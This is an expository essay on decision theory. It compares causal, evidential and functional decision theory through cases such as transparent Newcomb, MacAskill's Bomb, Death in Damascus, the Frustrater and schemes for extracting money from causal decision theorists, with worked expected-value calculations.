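In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. If it is, she should take both boxes under CDT, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. This time EDT gives the same answer, because she already knows what the box contains and the probability of the million is therefore 1 given either act. If the box is empty, she should again take both under both theories, for $1,000 instead of nothing.

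FDT recommends leaving the thousand. Suppose that the predictor forecasts, with 99% accuracy, what she would do if she saw the million, and puts it there only if it expects her to leave the thousand. If she would take both boxes whenever the million was missing, her two possible policies are worth

leave the thousand when the million is there: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

always take both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

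FDT compares these figures even when she is looking at the million, so she should give up $1,000 that she could take without risk.

FDT's recommendation when the box is empty depends on the predictor's rule. Under the rule above, what she would do with an empty box doesn't affect whether the predictor fills it, so she may take both. Schwarz describes a predictor that just forecasts whether she will take one box, and he thinks FDT would then recommend taking only the empty box. But no predictor could reliably make that forecast about an agent who takes both boxes when she sees the million and only the empty box when she doesn't, because she would do the opposite of whatever it predicted.

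Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of FDT will almost always see a full box, and followers of the other two theories an empty one. The dispute about who ends up richer is the same as before, except that EDT now sides with CDT. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were evidential theorists. Many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. They thought a commitment to one-boxing would make the million likely, which is closer to FDT's reasoning than to EDT's.

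EDT's change of advice has an odd consequence. Suppose the box is opaque, but someone offers to open it before an agent who follows EDT chooses. If she looks, she will take both boxes, and the predictor has probably foreseen this. EDT therefore assigns a value of $11,000 to looking and $990,000 to not looking, so it advises her to pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing what is in the box. An agent who follows CDT will take both boxes whether or not she looks, so she has no reason to pay.

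### MacAskill's Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which following FDT leads to a painful death rather than the loss of $1,000. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it may contain a bomb that would burn her slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict which box she would take, and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying that it had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet another agent or face another prediction.

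| | The bomb is in Left | Left is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Left | Burns to death | Loses nothing |
| Takes Right | Pays $100 | Pays $100 |

Since the bomb is there, CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left. If her procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and the predictor would almost certainly have left the box empty. Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. The expected losses are

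Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Right: 100

Left comes out better unless D is more than 10²⁶ dollars. Such a high figure would be hard to defend, because people accept far greater risks of death to save $100.

MacAskill thinks FDT violates a principle that should constrain any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state she is in and what each act would give her there should choose the act with the highest payoff. In Bomb, she knows the bomb is in Left, so she will die if she takes Left and lose $100 if she takes Right. The principle therefore requires Right. FDT violates it by evaluating Left according to what would have been in the box if her procedure had returned something else, which gives nearly all the weight to a state she knows is not the actual one. The person who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box violates the principle in the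 same way, though she loses less.

Some philosophers hold that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. That is true for CDT, but for EDT the certainty must be almost complete. Suppose the chooser thinks there is one chance in a billion that the note is false. If she takes Left, then either the predictor made a mistake or the note is false, and a false note is about 10¹⁵ times more likely. EDT would therefore recommend Left, because taking it would be excellent evidence that there is no bomb. CDT would still recommend Right, unless she was already almost certain that she would take Left. So EDT reliably recommends the safe box only if we take MacAskill's stipulation of certainty literally.

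### What the simulation saw

MacAskill does not state whether the simulated chooser also read a note. This matters because FDT treats the outputs for different inputs separately. If the simulation saw no note and no bomb, its choice shows what the real chooser would do without that information. She can then take Left when there is no note and Right when a note warns her of a bomb, as FDT recommends. Commenters pointed this out soon after MacAskill published his argument in 2019, and others did again in 2025.

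*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a July 2026 post by an author sympathetic to FDT, closes this gap. It rewrites the case so that the chooser can see the bomb and the predictor has forecast what she would do on seeing it. It also drops the simulation and replaces the $100 with a few hours of cleaning up glitter. FDT still recommends taking the bomb. The unclear wording of the original therefore does little to help FDT's defenders, most of whom accept that FDT recommends Left and try to explain why this is reasonable.

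### Judging the policy before the prediction

Demski's main reply is that a choice should be judged by the probabilities that define the decision problem, before the chooser learns which outcome she is in. By that standard, the odds that someone who takes Left will save $100 are a trillion trillion to one in her favour. He compares the objection to that of a gambler who loses a very favourable bet and then complains that it no longer looks rational. He also thinks that anyone who describes a decision problem should have in mind a way of predictably putting agents into it. In Bomb, that way is the predictor's procedure, which almost never puts Left-takers in front of a bomb.

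The stated error rate supports this calculation, but the comparison with gambling is weak. A gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, whereas the chooser can still pay $100 and live. A closer comparison is a gambler who can cancel the bet after losing it. Few people would advise him to accept the loss on the grounds that the bet had been a good one. Demski can answer that the other party would never have offered the bet if it had foreseen the cancellation. That is correct, but it is a reason to be a person who doesn't cancel, and the causal theorist denies that it is also a reason not to cancel now.

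MacAskill objected that judging choices by earlier probabilities would make agents ignore what they learn. For example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but tasted both kinds and preferred hummus, would still have to choose avocado. Demski answers this well by evaluating policies, which assign a choice to each thing the agent might learn. The best policy here is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. Judging policies by the earlier probabilities usually leads to the same choice as updating on the evidence. The two methods differ when what the agent would do in one situation affects her prospects in another, as it does when someone predicts her behavior.

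A case from June 2026 removes the improbability that Demski relies on. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes only those it expects to cut off a leg thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. If being awake is worth more than a leg, FDT recommends cutting off the leg when the time comes. Its followers can't call this a freak accident, because nearly all of them wake up and later lose a leg. They can reply that they are still better off than people who never woke, and that the case is Parfit's hitchhiker with a larger sacrifice. The comparison is accurate, but it makes their position on the hitchhiker harder to accept, because it suggests that many people want her to pay only because $1,000 is a small sum for someone whose life has been saved.

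### Might the chooser be the simulation?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of FDT from August 2025, denies that the chooser knows she will burn when she takes Left. The simulation has the same relevant experiences as the real person, so she cannot tell which one she is. If she is the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real box empty.

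The post compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical white rooms after a coin toss. A box in front of him contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. He should take it, because its expected value is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. He would be mistaken to ask what he should do given that the coin landed tails, because he does not know that it did. The post claims that she would make the same mistake if she asked what to do given that the bomb is there.

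MacAskill's predictor runs a simulation, so this reply fits the original case. But Bentham's Bulldog points out that if we stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, the chooser knows that she is not the simulation. A commenter on the 2025 post suggested replacing the simulation with a careful analysis of her brain. FDT would still recommend Left, although she would have no reason to suspect that she was a simulation. Another commenter, who thought that MacAskill had misapplied FDT, agreed that the theory does not require agents to wonder whether they are simulations. The reply therefore does not explain FDT's advice, even if it makes that advice easier to accept in one version of the case.

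Where a conscious simulation is possible, a causal theorist can take it into account too, as Neal does in Newcomb's problem. But in Bomb a simulated chooser could save the real person only $100 by taking Left, while a real one would lose her life. Let s be the probability that she is the simulation, and suppose that she cares fully about the real person and regards death as being as bad as losing $10,000,000. CDT then recommends Left only if

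s × 100 > (1 − s) × 10,000,000,

or s is above about 0.99999. Someone who expects to take Right should think that the note will be read twice, once by the simulation and once by the real person, so for her s is only about one half. Someone who is sure that she will take Left should be nearly certain that she is the simulation, because in her case the real person almost never receives such a note. An agent who chooses Left because choosing it would be evidence that she is simulated is reasoning as EDT recommends, not CDT.

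As in Newcomb's problem, the argument also fails if the chooser cares only about herself, in which case she should take Right. One commenter on MacAskill's note thinks this is the version of Bomb that works against theories like FDT, at least for human beings. These theories assign values to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", so they cannot represent a person who cares about herself but not about her copies. The commenter doesn't consider this a serious problem for designing an AI, which need not have such values, but people plausibly do have them.

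### Bargains across chance outcomes

Defenders of FDT have also attacked Guaranteed Payoffs itself. If the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker never makes mistakes, the rescued hitchhiker is certain of her situation and of what paying would cost, so the principle forbids her to pay. Anyone who thinks she should pay simply because of the driver's prediction therefore rejects the principle.

A commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, offered a simpler example. A good predictor bets $2 against an agent's $1 on a fair coin. Nobody can enforce payment, and when the predictor loses, it pays only if it expects that she would have paid had she lost. An agent who pays when she loses therefore gains an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet. But once she has lost, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep her dollar. If the predictor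 can foresee this, it will never pay her the $2.

This shows that the principle has a drawback, and that violating it is not always absurd. It is also a problem for anyone who would pay the dollar but not take Left. In both cases the agent accepts a certain loss because a policy of doing so had good prospects. The possible loss in Bomb is far worse, but it is so improbable that Left is the better choice in advance, with an expected gain of nearly $100. However, paying the dollar after losing the toss benefits nobody. The agent did not win the toss, just as the box was not empty, and MacAskill stipulates that no future predictor will reward her for being consistent. A causal theorist can say that she should have committed before the toss to paying, but that without such a commitment she should keep the dollar.

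The July 2026 post tries to end the stalemate by conceding this last point. It suggests presenting FDT as a study of which commitments it would have been good to make, rather than as a theory of rational choice. Someone who has resolved always to act as she would have wanted to commit herself to acting may, out of loyalty to her past self, take the bomb while admitting that the choice is irrational. The post's author doesn't think this is the whole truth, but thinks it makes the advice easier to understand.

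If the causal theorist accepts this description, little about the act itself remains in dispute. But Bomb is awkward even for the recommendation to commit, because the predictor is long dead and a resolution may come too late to influence it. The post replies that such timing hardly matters for real people, but it may matter for the chooser in Bomb. If she resolved after the prediction, then by CDT's standards her resolution was a mistake from the start, because it exposed her to the bomb and could no longer save her $100.

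### Procreation and the charge of unfairness

In Bomb, followers of FDT do badly only when the predictor makes an extremely rare mistake. Schwarz's case of the man who thinks that his father used FDT to decide whether to have children, which he calls Procreation, does not depend on such a mistake. Suppose the man values a happy life without children at 10, a miserable life with them at 2, and never having existed at 0. Let r be the probability that his father would not have had him if FDT had advised against having children. FDT then gives the following values:

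no children: (1 − r) × 10 + r × 0 = 10 − 10r

children: 2

If r is above 0.8, FDT recommends having children. CDT recommends against it, and so does EDT, because he already knows that he exists and his choice gives him no evidence otherwise. On these figures, a follower of FDT gets a life worth 2, while a follower of CDT with the same kind of father gets one worth 10.

Commenters on Schwarz's post objected that the story is inconsistent. If the father's choice was exactly the same, he too must have had reason to think that his own father faced it, and so on back through the generations. The first man in the line had no such reason, so he would have had no children, and the son would not exist. Schwarz answers that the son needs only a reasonable belief that his father faced the same choice, and a reasonable belief can be false. This removes the contradiction, but the son may then be miserable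 because of a false belief about his father.

In 2022 another commenter complained that the case singles out FDT for punishment. A follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a bad one, whereas a follower of FDT chooses between a bad life and no life, so the commenter thought it unfair to compare their results. But both men already exist, and the same act would have the same effects for either of them. Nonexistence is an option for the follower of FDT only if we evaluate his options as FDT does, and Schwarz disputes that way of evaluating them. The commenter is right that the father's theory makes a difference. If every father followed the same theory as his son, followers of CDT who expected fatherhood to make them miserable would have no sons, and few people would be left to enjoy the better life that CDT makes possible. Whether that counts against CDT depends on whether a theory of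 choice should get credit for bringing its followers into existence.

Schwarz also describes a problem that rewards two-boxers, Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the original problem, but a demon has put the million in the opaque one only if it expects the agent would take both boxes in the original. Everyone should now take both. Those who would one-box in the original usually get $1,000, and those who would two-box usually get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than Newcomb's problem. But the demon rewards what people would do in a different problem, so Newcomb's Revenge fails Yudkowsky and Soares's test of fairness.

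Even so, the example undermines the claim that one-boxers generally do better. If an agent is equally likely to face either problem and the predictions are 99% accurate, one-boxers get 500,500 on average and two-boxers get 501,000. A commenter replied that people face something like Newcomb's problem whenever others decide whether to trust them, while vengeful demons are rare. That may well be right, but then the advantage of being a one-boxer depends on which predictors happen to exist. Schwarz answers, much as he did about blackmail, that real people also care about things like integrity and reputation.

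### Evidence, causes and the safe box

Guaranteed Payoffs does not mention causes, and EDT satisfies it, so one commenter was wrong to complain that it simply assumes CDT. An evidential theorist can take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of herself, and still refuse the bomb once she is certain it is there. The Bomb case therefore gives her no reason to become a causal theorist.

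The bomb case also does not show that logical dependence is irrelevant to choice. The advice to take Left comes from combining logical dependence with a rule that evaluates policies as if the agent had not yet learned what she knows. These two parts can be separated, a point made in the July 2026 post. An agent could consider what would follow from each output of a shared procedure, but only among the possibilities her evidence leaves open. She would still stay silent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy, because she has not yet seen what the copy chose, but she would take both transparent boxes and pay $100 to avoid the bomb. An evidential theorist who judged policies by the probabilities she had before getting her evidence would take Left without FDT's suppositions about mathematics.

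Bomb is therefore a strong argument against ignoring what one knows when choosing. It counts against FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, but a causal theorist who wants to defeat EDT needs cases in which the agent is still uncertain about the state of the world and her act is evidence about it.

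## Death in Damascus and bets against a predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can be certain that she will take both boxes and still think that taking both is best. In some other problems with a predictor, no act still looks best to her once she is certain she will perform it. The more confident she becomes that she will perform one act, the more evidence she has that another would turn out better, and if she leans towards the other act, the evidence starts to favour the first. Philosophers call this decision instability. Critics of CDT have used it to construct cases in which agents who follow the theory predictably do badly, including some in which they lose money to anyone who can predict them slightly better than chance.

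The best-known example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory. A woman in Damascus meets Death, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or travel to Aleppo. Death has already written in his appointment book the city where he expects to find her, and he will go there whatever she does. His forecasts are never wrong. If they are in the same city tomorrow, she dies, and otherwise she lives. Suppose she values survival at 100 and the journey at −10.

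| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Goes to Aleppo | 90 | −10 |

EDT gives staying a value of 0 and going a value of −10, because Death will be wherever she is. It therefore recommends staying, which at least saves the fare. CDT treats Death's location as something she cannot affect. Let p be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Since the forecasts are perfect, p is also her credence that Death will be there. Then

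U(stay) = 100p

U(go) = 100(1 − p) − 10 = 90 − 100p

If she is sure that she will stay, going scores 90 and staying scores 0. If she is sure that she will go, staying scores 100 and going scores −10. CDT is indifferent only when 100p = 90 − 100p, or p = 0.45, where each act scores 45. Even if Death's forecasts are imperfect, she cannot settle on either act without preferring the other, as long as Death is right more than 55% of the time about both.

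The score of 45 is peculiar because she knows she will die whichever city she chooses. Carlsmith pointed out the same mismatch between causal scores and expected results in the case of the copied AI system.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which an agent's evaluation of her options changes her beliefs about what she will do. Arntzenius and Joyce both use this model to say what CDT implies in unstable cases. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain how it works. Suppose the woman starts with p = 0.1, so that staying scores 10 and going scores 80. She regards herself as someone who follows CDT, so the higher score for going is evidence that she will go, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. She should take this evidence into account before acting, so she raises p, say to 0.3, and recalculates the scores,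 which are now 30 and 60. She continues until p reaches 0.45, when the scores are equal and give her no new evidence.

Her confidence in the more attractive act has to rise gradually. If she became certain of it at once, she would swing back and forth between the two cities forever.

The equilibrium determines what she should believe, but philosophers disagree about what she should then do. Arntzenius thinks CDT gives no further guidance. Joyce thinks she may choose either act, or toss a coin with any bias she likes. Schwarz discusses the idea that decision theory should recommend states of mind rather than acts, in which case a rational agent in an unstable problem would be undecided.

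Soares and Levinstein assume that she chooses with something like a mental coin whose bias matches her credences, because otherwise her credences would be badly calibrated over many such cases. She would then go to Aleppo 45% of the time and pay 10 to die there. A causal theorist can say that each time she goes, she would have lived if she had stayed. That is true on the ordinary reading of the counterfactual, but she cannot use this fact, because Death foresees her choice either way. Under FDT she stays, because supposing that her procedure returns "go" includes supposing that Death is in Aleppo too.

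### The psychopath button

In 2007, Andy Egan presented a case in which instability seems to make CDT's advice lethal. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she would much rather live with them than die. She is fairly sure that she is not a psychopath and fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Given her present beliefs, CDT recommends pressing, but once she had pressed the button, she would expect to die.

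Deliberation to equilibrium changes this. Suppose that pressing is worth 10 if she survives and −90 if she does not, that leaving the button alone is worth 0, and that psychopaths, and only they, press such buttons. If p is her credence that she will press it, then

U(press) = 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p,

which equals 0 at p = 0.1. So she should end up 90% confident that she will leave the button alone. Soares and Levinstein, who reject CDT, think this is close to the right answer. But the two acts score equally at equilibrium, so on Joyce's view she may still press the button. People who find pressing it absurd will probably want a theory that forbids it, not one that only makes it unlikely.

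The equilibrium looks less reassuring in a related case that Soares and Levinstein take from Joyce's discussion of Egan. A citizen must decide whether to shoot a despot. For the country, hitting him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the rest, only 10% shoot, and they always hit. Before she leans either way, the citizen gives herself a 20% chance of having the lesion, so shooting scores 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and CDT seems to recommend it. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so the average result of shooting is about −16.7. Deliberation stops when her credence that she has the lesion reaches 0.25, and by then she is about 32% confident that she will shoot. If her choices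 match her credences, she will shoot roughly one time in three, although shooting usually ends badly.

Egan's remedy is for agents to use the causal beliefs that they would have after performing an act. Given that the citizen shoots, she is only one third confident that she would hit if she shot, so his rule advises her not to. Egan wanted a theory that would give this advice and still recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows that his rule turns into EDT. If the citizen does shoot, then "if she were to shoot, she would hit" is true exactly when she hits. Therefore

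P(if A were done, O would result | A) = P(O | A),

and Egan's rule recommends one-boxing. Gibbard and Harper had already proved this equation, and Fusco extends it to Lewis's version of CDT, in which the counterfactuals state chances.

Given this proof, a causal theorist can dismiss Egan's rule as a restatement of EDT, but she still has to explain why an agent should ignore causal beliefs that she knows she will soon have, and that will be better informed than her present ones. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases don't refute CDT if Newcomb's problem doesn't. This seems right if the complaint is only that CDT ignores what an act would reveal, since CDT does the same in Newcomb's problem. But two-boxers think two-boxing is the best act even when they are sure they will do it, whereas an agent who is sure she will press the button no longer thinks pressing it is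 best.

### A coin and a mountain

Equilibrium does not help in a case that Soares and Levinstein borrow from Ahmed. The journey to Aleppo is now free, survival is worth $1,000, and someone offers to sell the woman a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it, but not how it will land. If she tosses the coin to choose the city, she has an even chance of surviving, but if she chooses for herself, she will certainly die. She should obviously buy the coin, and EDT and FDT both recommend it.

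CDT does not recommend buying the coin. The scores of staying and going add up to 1,000 whatever she thinks about Death's location, so at least one of them is 500 or more. Buying the coin gives her a half chance of each act and costs $1, so it scores 499. Even a free coin could only tie with her best option, because an average is never higher than the largest number in it. CDT's advice is very hard to accept, because paying $1 could turn certain death into an even chance of surviving.

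Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they designed Death on Olympus to work against every standard version. The woman can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If she dies there, she gets to talk to the gods, which she values at $1,501, so dying on Olympus is worth $500 on balance. Her survival is still worth $1,000, and Death again predicts perfectly.

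| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, so CDT forbids it. But anyone who climbs gets 500, and everyone else gets nothing. EDT and FDT both recommend climbing.

A committed two-boxer can reply that Newcomb's problem already shows that people who choose dominated acts sometimes do better. Someone who meets Death on Olympus could have had another $500 by going elsewhere, just as a one-boxer could have had another $1,000. The cases differ, though, because two-boxers can say that most of them never had a chance at the million, whereas every column here contains a $1,000 payoff and followers of CDT always miss it. They also can't settle on any of the three acts, because once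 they become sure of one, another looks better. A two-boxer could therefore climb the mountain without contradicting herself, but she would need an argument for two-boxing that does not rely on dominance.

### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells make such an argument in *Why Take Both Boxes?*. They think that two-boxing is correct but that CDT is false as a general rule. Their main case is the Frustrater, in which an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her has put $100 in B if he expected her to take A, $100 in A if he expected her to take B, or $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope.

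| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Takes B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Takes the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The values of the two boxes add up to $100 in every column, so their scores under CDT also add up to 100, and at least one box scores 50 or more. The envelope scores 40, so CDT never recommends it. But people who take a box usually get nothing, and Spencer and Wells think a rational agent would take the envelope.

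They point out that the case doesn't need a mysterious being. A commuter can drive home by either of two highways or take a ferry. She knows that one highway is slightly faster than the ferry today and the other is much slower, but she doesn't know which is which. She also thinks that other drivers reason as she does, so if she chooses a highway, it is probably the crowded one. If the possible saving and delay have the same proportions as the Frustrater's payoffs, then under CDT she should never take the ferry. This version is useful because nobody in it rewards or punishes a way of thinking, though a real commuter could presumably learn from experience that the highways are a bad bet.

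Solomon argues in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that the envelope is attractive because people dislike risk. Many would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100, and defenders of CDT can accept this preference or call it irrational, as they would in any other case. This explanation is plausible for these sums, but we can test it by changing them. If the envelope contained $5, very few people would be risk-averse enough to prefer it to an even chance of $100. Yet someone who trusts the predictor would still have a reason to take the $5, since people who take a box almost always get nothing.

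Spencer and Wells give another case, in which risk aversion makes no difference to what a causal theorist should do. An agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives whatever is in the box of that colour. One box contains $100 and the other is empty. The predictor put the money in the box whose button he expected her not to press. He predicts 90% of right-handed presses correctly but only 50% of left-handed ones, and she gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. On average, right-handed pressers receive 0.1 × 100 + 5 = $15 and left-handed pressers receive 0.5 × 100 = $50. But whichever button she presses and wherever the money is, using her right hand pays $5 more than using her left. Using the right hand therefore dominates, and a causal theorist has to do it.

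Spencer and Wells deny that this is just Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers because their rooms contain less money. In the button case, every room contains exactly $105, so left-handed pressers end up richer by choosing better.

Their more fundamental reason is that a rational agent should maximise causal expected value only if she can know which act maximises it, and would still know this on learning that she will perform that act. A two-boxer meets this condition, but someone facing the Frustrater does not. Once she knows she will take A, she thinks B would have been better. For such cases they propose that she maximise some other quantity that can guide her steadily.

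They do not think she should simply choose whichever act is stable. Their example, from Skyrms, has three shells. If the predictor expects her to choose shell J, he puts $1 under J and nothing under the others. If he expects K, he puts $9 under K and $10 under L, and if he expects L, he puts $10 under K and $9 under L. Only J is stable, since after choosing K or L she would wish she had chosen the other. But it would be foolish to settle for $1 when she could have about $9.

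The result is a restricted version of CDT that still recommends two-boxing. It is still an open question whether this position is tenable. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems and conclude that it is hard to defend both two-boxing and taking the envelope.

### Preferring $35 to $40

Intuitions about the Frustrater have not persuaded most causal theorists, so Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, tries to argue from a principle. An agent can enter Room 1, where she will receive $35, or Room 2, where she will face the Frustrater, who has already predicted what she would do there. At least one option in Room 2 is certain to pay $40. Spencer's Guaranteed Principle says that if some option in one decision is certain to pay more than every option in another, a perfectly rational agent always prefers to face the first decision. His reason is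 that extra options can't make a decision worse for someone who will choose well among them.

A follower of CDT prefers Room 1. She knows that in Room 2 she would take one of the boxes and probably find it empty. If the predictor is nearly perfect, she expects almost nothing there. Even with a less reliable predictor, she would expect only $26 in one example Spencer calculates. Her preference for Room 1 is sensible, given how she would choose in Room 2. Spencer objects that a rational agent should never have to protect herself from her own way of choosing.

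A causal theorist might answer that extra options sometimes harm a rational agent because other people respond to them. For example, someone who is able to surrender is easier to threaten. But here nobody's response can harm the agent if she takes the envelope, since it contains $40 whatever the Frustrater predicted. The plan of entering Room 2 and taking the envelope also beats $35, but she rejects it because she knows that she will prefer a box once she is in the room. Spencer considers letting her evaluate whole plans from outside the room. CDT would then recommend entering Room 2, but to take a box. He also denies that an agent can choose now what she will do later.

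*Frustration and Delay* describes a more expensive version. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000 and the other is empty. The agent may take either box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. A brain scan has already determined which box she will ultimately take. *Frustration and Delay* claims that an agent who follows CDT will decline the $1,000, although she can foresee that this will leave her $1,000 poorer with no other benefit. If the million went into the box that the scan did not indicate, she declines because she evaluates the two choices differently. She is uncertain now where the million is, so taking at least one of the boxes now has an expected value of $500,000 or more. But she treats her later choice as an event to predict, and she predicts that she will pick the empty box.

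### Two boxes at a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, show how a seller could make money from this kind of instability. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

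| The seller predicted | Box 1 contains | Box 2 contains |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box he buys, there is a 25% chance that it contains the money, so he can expect to make

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

He could also walk away and lose nothing. EDT therefore recommends buying neither box, and so does FDT.

For CDT, let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. The probability that box 1 contains the money is p₂ + p₀, and the probability that box 2 contains it is p₁ + p₀. These add up to 1 + p₀, because p₁, p₂ and p₀ add up to 1. So at least one of the boxes has a probability of one half or more, and buying that box scores at least

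0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Buying nothing scores 0, so CDT recommends buying a box whatever the buyer's exact credences are. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he chose is worth only $0.75 on average, and he wishes he had not bought it.

The loss grows with the seller's accuracy. If she is right with probability a, he loses 3a − 2 dollars on average, which is $0.70 at 90% and the full $1 at 100%. With $3 in the boxes, she needs to be right more than two thirds of the time to make a profit. A less accurate seller can use a smaller sum. CDT recommends buying as long as the sum is more than $2, and at 55% accuracy she profits from any sum below about $2.22. At $2.10, he would still expect to gain at least $0.05 from one of the boxes, but would lose $0.055 on average.

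Newcomb's problem is in one respect less damaging to CDT than Oesterheld and Conitzer's case. A two-boxer gets less than she might have but doesn't lose anything, and nobody has a financial motive to put her in that position, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller has an obvious financial motive to make the offer.

### Paying to avoid the offer

Causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to calculate expectations, so an expected loss may not persuade everyone. A Dutch book is a set of bets or trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer construct one by adding an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether he will accept, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will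 do on Tuesday.

A CDT buyer pays the $0.20 because he knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so. He could have kept his money by declining both offers. The trouble comes from what he will do on Tuesday, since a follower of EDT who expected to switch to CDT overnight would also pay.

Causal theorists already accept that their theory's advice about Newcomb's problem changes once the predictor has made the prediction. EDT's advice also changes when the boxes are transparent, and Conitzer himself published a Dutch book against some evidential theorists in 2015. But in those Newcomb cases, the advice changes because the agent loses her influence over the prediction or sees what is in the box. Neither happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday, since the boxes are already full or empty on Monday and he learns nothing new about them overnight. What changes is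 that by Tuesday he treats his purchase as a choice, rather than as something to predict.

### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed had looked for a sure loss in a different way, by offering the agent a bet on whether Newcomb's predictor was right. In Spencer's version, the transparent box contains $10, and the opaque box contains $50 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a debt of $50 otherwise. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. If she bets that he was right, she wins $25 or loses $75, and if she bets that he was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

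| | $50 in the opaque box | A $50 debt in the opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bets that he was right | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box only, bets that he was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets that he was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bets that he was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose that the predictor is 90% accurate. Both CDT and EDT then recommend that the agent bet he was right, whichever boxes she has taken. If she foresees that she will bet this way, she knows that taking both boxes will lose her $15. Let x be her credence, before she chooses, that the opaque box contains the $50. For CDT, the expected value of taking only that box is 75x − 125(1 − x) = 200x − 125, which is below −15 whenever x is below 0.55. At x = 0.5 it is −25, so CDT recommends taking both boxes and losing $15, although she could have guaranteed herself $25 by taking only the opaque box and betting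 against the predictor. EDT also recommends against the guaranteed $25, but in favor of taking only the opaque box and betting that the predictor was right, which is worth 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 125 = $55 on average.

Spencer doesn't count this against CDT. He compares the agent before and after her first choice to two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. At x = 0.5, the earlier player does better by taking both boxes and the later player does better by betting that the predictor was right, whatever the other player does. Two rational players can do badly together in this way, and he thinks one person at two times can too.

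A causal theorist may also be able to avoid the loss by asking where x comes from. If the agent becomes sure that she will take only the opaque box, x rises to 0.9 and that choice scores 55. If she becomes sure that she will take both, x falls to 0.1 and taking both is better. Both states are stable, but they lead to very different results.

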